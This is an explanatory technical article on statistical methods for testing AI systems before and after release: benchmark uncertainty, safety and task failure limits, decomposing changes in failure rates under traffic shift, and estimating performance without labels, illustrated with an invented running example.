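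The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software repositories. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the benchmark's February 2026 leaderboard in *SOTA or Luck?*. They estimated how much luck had raised the leading score, first treating the tasks as independent and then allowing results on tasks from the same repository to be correlated. The estimate rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 percentage points, but the number of models in the leading group fell from 13 to 4.

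That result may seem surprising, because related tasks usually make a comparison less certain. One possible reason is that models find the same repositories difficult, so some of the shared variation cancels out when they are compared. The method that treated tasks as independent also resampled only 268 tasks at a time, which adds noise and makes more models look tied. The fall from 13 to 4 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of repositories, but it does show that a ranking based on 500 tasks can depend heavily on how the analyst treats the 12 repositories behind them.

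*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which compares two software setups for the same coding model, gives a more direct example of lost certainty. On SWE-bench Verified, one setup solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks than the other. It did better in six of 11 repositories and tied in the other five, but a test that counted only which setup did better in each repository gave an adjusted p-value of 0.0625. This is above the usual 5% threshold, partly because the test ignores the size of each win.

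Repeating a task has the same limitation. If $\rho = 0.5$, ten runs of each of 300 tasks give about as much information as 545 independent tasks, and more runs could not raise that above 600. A tester should also state whether the failure rate counts tasks or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* criticises a safety result for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was given as four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers could not calculate the rate per response.

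NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the test includes only some of the possible questions, but a stability test needs to measure it because future users will bring new tasks. NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question. These models can narrow the margin of error, but they require more assumptions. Resampling whole sources to calculate the standard error is simpler, but it is unreliable with only a dozen sources.

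### Testing many categories at once

When a system has to pass every test, testers don't need to make their thresholds stricter to account for the number of tests. They usually do so when they run many tests, because some results will look significant by chance. But as Zhang and colleagues explain, an unacceptable system exceeds the limit in at least one category, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test in that category. It has to pass that test to be released, so its chance of release is also at most 5%, however many other categories there are.

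Setting separate limits for each category makes a good system less likely to pass. Five categories, each with a task limit and a safety limit, make ten tests. If a good system has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% requires a 97.8% chance of passing each test, which takes about 2.2 times as many tasks. The developer may prefer to set separate limits only for the most important categories and use the overall rate for the rest.

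A developer who tests several versions and releases any that passes needs to correct for the number of versions tested. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 100 slightly harmful versions, at least one passed 97.5% of the time without a correction. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the versions reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing the worst mixture after seeing the results causes a different bias, which a second sample can remove.

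### Setting the limits

Statistics can show whether a system is within a limit, but the limit has to be based on how much harm the developer is willing to accept. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a power analysis to choose the number of test items but does not cover how to interpret the results.

An absolute limit relates directly to harm. If the assistant in the running example gives a million responses a day, a safety limit of 0.20% allows 2,000 failures a day. A developer who finds that number unacceptable needs a lower limit, even if the current system cannot meet it.

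A relative limit is better at showing that something has gone wrong. If the safety failure rate for writing doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.007 percentage points, but the developer should still find out why. Relative limits are less useful on their own because permitted rises accumulate, so if each release may raise the failure rate by 20%, the rate can double in four releases. It is safer to use both kinds of limit and to measure every rise from a fixed baseline, not from the previous release.

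The margin can also be based on an earlier improvement. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin so that at least half of that improvement is preserved. If the last release had cut task failures from 11% to 7.25%, this rule would allow the failure rate to rise by about 1.9 points. When the earlier improvement is small, the paper instead uses twice the standard error of the baseline measurement. This is a poor choice for a safety limit because a noisier measurement would allow more harm.

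Severe harms need their own limits because an overall limit of 0.20% counts a mildly misleading answer the same as instructions that could kill someone. If the limit for severe failures were 2 in 100,000, showing that a system meets it would take about 150,000 responses with no severe failures. For much rarer harms, tests of this size cannot establish whether the rate is low enough. For example, 100,000 responses without a failure would cut the odds that the rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000 by less than half. The developer then has to rely on other evidence, such as how well independent safeguards work. Developers should also investigate every severe failure, even if the measured rate is within the limit.

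Better task performance should not offset more safety failures. A combined score that counted each safety failure as ten task failures would allow the safety failure rate to rise from 0.132% to 0.232% if the task failure rate fell by one percentage point. The people who benefit from better writing help may not be the people harmed by bad medical advice. The system must also meet the task limit, since otherwise it could pass by refusing everything.

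### Pass, fail or inconclusive

For each limit, the tester calculates a lower and an upper 95% bound on the failure rate or on its rise:

- **Pass:** every upper bound is below its limit.
- **Fail:** at least one lower bound is above its limit.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

The table shows this rule applied to separate mixtures in the running example, assuming the measured rates equal the true ones. The task results come from the library of 2,000 tasks, and the safety results come from a replay of 200,000 conversations. "Expected range" means the worst mixture within the bounds based on each category's past movement and the planned calendar tool.

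| Test (invented data) | Estimate | Lower to upper bound | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task failures, expected range | 8.50% | 7.5% to 9.5% | 10% | Pass |
| Task failures, ten points from writing to agentic tool use | 9.35% | 8.3% to 10.4% | 10% | Inconclusive |
| Safety failures, expected range | 0.195% | 0.174% to 0.215% | 0.20% | Inconclusive |
| Safety failures, ten points from writing to agentic tool use | 0.230% | 0.203% to 0.257% | 0.20% | Fail |

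The ten-point move to agentic tool use is outside the expected range, so the release decision does not depend on it. The result is still a reason for the developer to keep agentic traffic from growing that far. Within the expected range, the system passes on task failures but its safety result is inconclusive, so the overall result is inconclusive.

If the system passes, the developer can release it and should record the mixtures and limits that the result covers. If it fails, the developer has to improve it or restrict the use that causes the problem, for example by giving the calendar tool to fewer users. Zhang and colleagues point out that a repaired system needs new test data, because the old results guided the repair.

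After an inconclusive result, the default is to keep the old system. This avoids any new harm from the update, but the old system may still be outside an absolute limit, because the shift in traffic affects it too. The developer can also collect more data, but should not keep adding tasks until the system passes, since some bad systems would eventually pass by chance. If the plan specifies two attempts in advance, each with a 2.5% error rate, the total error rate is at most 5%. The developer can also stop early without adding error once the remaining results cannot change the decision. Chen and Li found that this saved up to 71% of the planned runs when an update had made the model worse.

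In the running example, the estimated safety failure rate is only 0.005 percentage points below the limit, so an 80% chance of passing would require replaying about 7 million conversations, which is impractical. Reducing the safety failure rate for agentic tool use from 1.00% to 0.60% would be better. With a fresh replay of 200,000 conversations, the expected upper bound would then be about 0.17%, and the system would probably pass.

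## Checking the forecast after release

After release, the developer can check whether the stability forecast held, but only against a record made beforehand. The record should contain:

- the assumed mixture, the dates of the traffic behind it, and the version of the classifier that sorted it
- the task and safety failure rates for each category, with the number of graded tasks
- the tested distance and any bounds on single categories
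- the pass limits
- the versions of the model, system prompt, tools, safeguards, task library and grader
- a random sample of the traffic itself, as far as privacy rules allow, so that the developer can sort it again later

The developer should set the categories before seeing the results, because splitting one afterward can make the forecast look better than it was. A test environment can distort failure rates, as OpenAI found with its replays, so it also helps to grade a sample of real traffic from the first week and use that sample's failure rates as the baseline for later comparisons.

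### Splitting a change in the failure rate

This example uses the assistant's original failure rates, as if the developer had released it without first making agentic tool use safer. Some months later, five percentage points of traffic have moved from writing to agentic tool use, whose safety failure rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.4%. The overall safety failure rate has risen from 0.132% to 0.221%, which is above the 0.20% limit.

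To find out how much of the rise comes from each change, the developer can use averages of the old and new values:

$$R' - R = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{r_k + r'_k}{2} \;+\; \sum_k \frac{w_k + w'_k}{2}\,(r'_k - r_k)$$

The first sum is the part from changed shares. Agentic tool use, with an average rate of 1.2%, gained five points of share, and writing, with an average rate of 0.02%, lost five. This adds 0.05 × (1.2 − 0.02) = 0.059 percentage points. The second sum is the part from changed rates. Agentic tool use had an average share of 7.5%, and its rate rose by 0.4 points, which adds 0.030 percentage points. The table compares this split with the two that use only old or only new values for each weight.

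| Split of the 0.089-point rise (invented data) | From the mixture | From the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old rates, new shares | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| New rates, old shares | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Averages | 0.059 | 0.030 |

The first two rows differ by 0.020 points, and averaging gives half of that amount to each part.

The developer should use the first row to judge the forecast. At the old rates, the new mixture would have had a safety failure rate of 0.181%, so the forecast was 0.040 percentage points too low. The higher agentic rate without the shift would have given 0.152%, so neither change alone would have broken the limit.

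The developer should respond to the two parts differently. The mixture part arises because the system receives more of the risky kind of task. The system still handles each kind as well as before, so the increase does not indicate a fault. For this part, the developer should calculate the effect of further growth in risky tasks, add agentic tasks to the library, and either make agentic tool use safer or slow its growth.

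To find the cause of the rate part, the developer can replay the old agentic conversations with the current system in the test environment used at release. If the failure rate has risen there too, the model or its safeguards probably changed. If it is still 1.0%, the tasks or the tools probably changed, and a second replay with a simulation of the current tools can help tell which.

Confirming a rise of this size takes a lot of data. With 10,000 graded agentic responses from each period, the 95% margin of error on the 0.4-point rise is about 0.3 points. With 300 from each, the developer would expect three failures before and four after.

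### Inputs without fixed categories

The formula above needs an old and a new failure rate for every category, so it cannot handle new categories. It also requires the developer to divide continuous attributes, such as the length of a request, into ranges. Cai and colleagues, who studied the employment model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, developed a method that avoids both problems.

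Failure rates are comparable only on inputs that occur in both populations. The method therefore compares them on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the old and new densities of input $x$, the shared distribution is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $R_p(x)$ and $R_q(x)$ be the failure rates on input $x$ in the old and new populations. The total change is then

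$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_p]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_q-R_p]}_{\text{changed failure rates}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}$$

The developer can't sample from the shared distribution directly, so they reweight the cases from each population using the same kind of classifier as in the two-sample test. If the two samples are the same size, each old case gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case gets a weight proportional to the probability that it is old. These probabilities never exceed 1, which avoids the very large weights that can make ordinary importance weighting unreliable.

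A case found in only one population gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the middle term. Its effect appears in the last term if the case exists only in the new population, and in the first term if it exists only in the old one.

Applied to the five categories in the example, the method attributes 0.018 points of the rise to harder familiar tasks, 0.027 to changed failure rates and 0.044 to tasks that used to be rarer, which is close to the split by averages. But the five-category figures would be the same if the old agentic tasks were as safe as before and the five extra points of traffic were all calendar tasks with a safety failure rate of 1.8%. Agentic tool use would still make up 10% of traffic and have a failure rate of 1.4%. In that case, if the inputs include which tool each task uses, the three terms become 0.003, zero and 0.086. The developer would then know to test calendar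 tasks instead of looking for a fault in the old agentic tasks.

Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data using shifts with known causes. When they left education out of the inputs, much of the drop in accuracy in Maryland appeared as changed failure rates, and adding education raised accuracy there from 61% to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, most of the drop came from rare or new inputs, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data overrepresented young people but included older people too, more of the drop came from familiar but harder inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

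The result depends on how the developer describes the inputs. In a satellite-image task, one training method was meant to make the model represent old and new images similarly. With this method, less of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs and more came from changed failure rates, but the model was no more accurate on the new images. For text, a developer would probably describe the inputs by their embeddings, and any difference the embeddings don't capture would appear as a changed failure rate.

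### Estimating performance before grades arrive

These checks require graded cases from the new traffic, which may take weeks to arrive. Several methods instead estimate performance from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If confidence is calibrated, its average on new cases estimates the model's accuracy on them.

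*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple variant. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old, graded cases below it equals the known failure rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated failure rate for new cases. If a model failed on 10% of old cases and 14% of new cases fall below the threshold, the estimate is 14%. In tests on image and text classifiers, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

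Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The same inputs and confidence scores can occur with different correct answers, and no one can tell from ungraded data which answers are correct. Every such estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

A model's reported confidence can become misleading even when only the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on every customer request. Four fifths of the requests are simple and the rest are complex. It gets 95% of the simple ones right and 70% of the complex ones, so its overall accuracy is 90% and its confidence is calibrated. If complex requests grow to three fifths of the total, accuracy falls to 80%, but the reported confidence stays at 90%.

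Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by recalibrating the confidence. They reweight the old, graded cases to match the new inputs, then use them to relearn how confidence corresponds to accuracy. In the example, 90% confidence would now count as 80%.

They tested the method on US census data with 959 combinations of dataset and model, divided into 36,557 batches of 2,000 cases. They measured errors in units of the chance variation in a batch's accuracy. The average error was 1.62 units when they assumed that accuracy had not changed, 1.58 with the threshold method, 1.08 with ordinary calibrated confidence, and 0.97 with the new method. Chance variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8 units, so little room for improvement remained. However, when accuracy had moved by less than two units, the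 assumption of no change was accurate enough.

The best method varies by case. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators. None of these corrections works if the correct answers change. For example, a model that learned last year's tax rules may answer this year's questions just as confidently and be wrong. Recalibration also cannot correct confidence on inputs unlike any in the graded data.

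*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a different weakness. A classifier trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and applying the same correction to every class can widen the gap. The paper's tool, MOVAL, calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several estimators. Li and colleagues tested it on six image tasks in 6,572 settings, including skin photographs and medical scans from other hospitals. For classification, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.09 percentage points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

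These results are only weak evidence about mixture shifts. The tool is mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner, and Li and colleagues advise users to check that the population has not changed. In an extreme test where only the two rarest of ten classes remained, separate calibration reduced the error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Li and colleagues recommend grading a small sample of new cases when a shift is severe, which is sensible for milder shifts too.

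### Separating changed users from faulty data

The inputs can also change because the software that supplies them has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening might fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It might also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening records and entered zeros. The model receives similar numbers in both cases, but the mistaken zeros have no bearing on whether a user will cancel.

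The table shows the error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Each correction works only when its assumption about the cause is right.

| What changed | Assume no effect | Assume users changed | Assume data broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records fail to load | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
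| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The proposed method reproduces both changes on old cases with known outcomes. The developer damages the old data in the same way, for example by deleting the same share of values, then reweights the old cases to match the new users, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Running the model on the resulting data gives an estimate of current performance. Running it again with one fault removed shows how much a repair would help.

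On twelve benchmark datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.4 percentage points under the assumption of no change, 2.6 with ordinary reweighting and 1.7 with the full method. On the music data, the errors were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0. These tests favoured the method because the researchers created the faults and supplied it with a list of those that had occurred. Its errors were larger when four faults occurred together and the list included only some of them.

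Leest and colleagues also followed the music model for twelve weeks, with five simulated faults and outcomes that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, user profiles failed to load for many subscribers, but fixing this would have helped little. A change in how the software recorded payment types did more damage. In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, so a change in subscribers that the method did not capture probably caused it.

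### How far these methods apply to language models

A classifier gives a probability for each of the few labels it can choose. A language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), not for whether its whole response is acceptable.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimate a model's accuracy on a group of tasks from how uncertain it was at each token. They train a small classifier to predict from a summary of this uncertainty whether each response is correct, then average the predictions over the group. In one test, they trained the classifier on one easy and one hard benchmark and estimated accuracy on eight other maths and science benchmarks. Across nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, the average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points.

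The estimates usually followed the differences between benchmarks closely, but benchmarks differ in difficulty much more than traffic does from one quarter to the next. Even an error of 3 points could hide a rise in the example's task failure rate from 7.25% to the 10% limit.

The method was less dependable for open-ended chat than for maths. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real user prompts in 11 categories, with a language model scoring the responses. The estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with those scores for four of the nine models, but no significant correlation for the other five. The test measured whether the method could tell better categories from worse ones, but not whether it estimated the overall level of performance correctly. A developer would have to retrain the small classifier after changing the settings used to run the model, so old estimates are least trustworthy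 just after an update.

A model's confidence can also become a worse guide to which of its answers are wrong. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests models that find names in financial text. It uses a common measure of error detection, the chance that a wrong answer gets lower confidence than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the text changed to news or tweets, this chance fell from 0.92 to about 0.62 for a model built for labelling text, and from 0.80 to about 0.70 for a small generative model. When the generative model answered several times, the answers it repeated most consistently were no longer the most reliable.

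This method is even less suited to safety failures, because a model can give a harmful answer with complete confidence. Safety failures are also too rare for it, since an error of 3 percentage points is more than 20 times the example's safety failure rate.

An AI developer often doesn't need to wait for grades the way a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, because a language model can grade a sample of responses the same day. People still need to check the model's grades, as they do for the library. Confidence can help find extra responses worth checking, as long as the developer estimates the failure rate from a random sample.

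Reproducing faults should carry over to agents more easily, because it relies on graded tasks instead of confidence. If a calendar service starts to time out on 10% of requests, the developer can run the library's calendar tasks once with 10% of requests timing out and once with none. The difference in failure rates estimates how much a repair would reduce failures. Leest and colleagues tested only models that use tables of data, so someone would need to check how accurate these estimates are for agents.

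### When to run a new test

The developer should decide before release which changes will trigger a new test. The thresholds below suit the running example.

| Trigger | Threshold (invented data) | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture passes the tested range | More than 10 points from the release mixture, or agentic tool use above 10% | Recalculate both failure rates with the new shares |
| A new category appears | 1% of traffic, or any share if the stakes are high | Add graded tasks of that kind to the library |
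| A failure rate moves | Agentic safety failures above 1.3% in a week | Split the change and look for its cause |
| The model, tools or safeguards change | Any change that could affect behaviour | Run the new version on the same tasks before full release |

The 1% threshold for a new category follows from the safety limit. If a new kind of task replaces writing in 1% of traffic, its safety failure rate would have to reach about 6.8% to push the overall rate past 0.20%. The classifier may at first put new tasks in an existing category or in "other", so people should regularly read a sample of the requests it classifies with low confidence.

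The threshold for flagging a changed rate has to allow for repeated checks. Five categories with two rates each give ten checks a week. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer will get about 26 false alarms a year. If the chance is 0.1%, there will be about one every two years. With 10,000 graded agentic responses a week and a well-measured baseline of 1.0%, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm puts the threshold at about 1.3%. A true rate of 1.4% would then set off the alarm in about three weeks out of four.

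A harmless change can set off an alarm based only on inputs. For example, a shift of ten points from writing to information reaches the edge of the tested range but hardly changes the safety failure rate. Białek and colleagues point out that measures of input drift don't indicate the direction or size of any effect on performance. The developer can recalculate the rates in minutes to check whether the new shares alone are a problem, then grade a fresh sample to check whether the rates within categories still hold. If they do, the developer can extend the tested range without changing the system.

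The system can also exceed its safety limit without setting off an input alarm. In the worked example, the mixture moved only five points and agentic tool use reached exactly 10% of traffic, so neither crossed its threshold. Only the graded responses would have shown that the system was over its safety limit.
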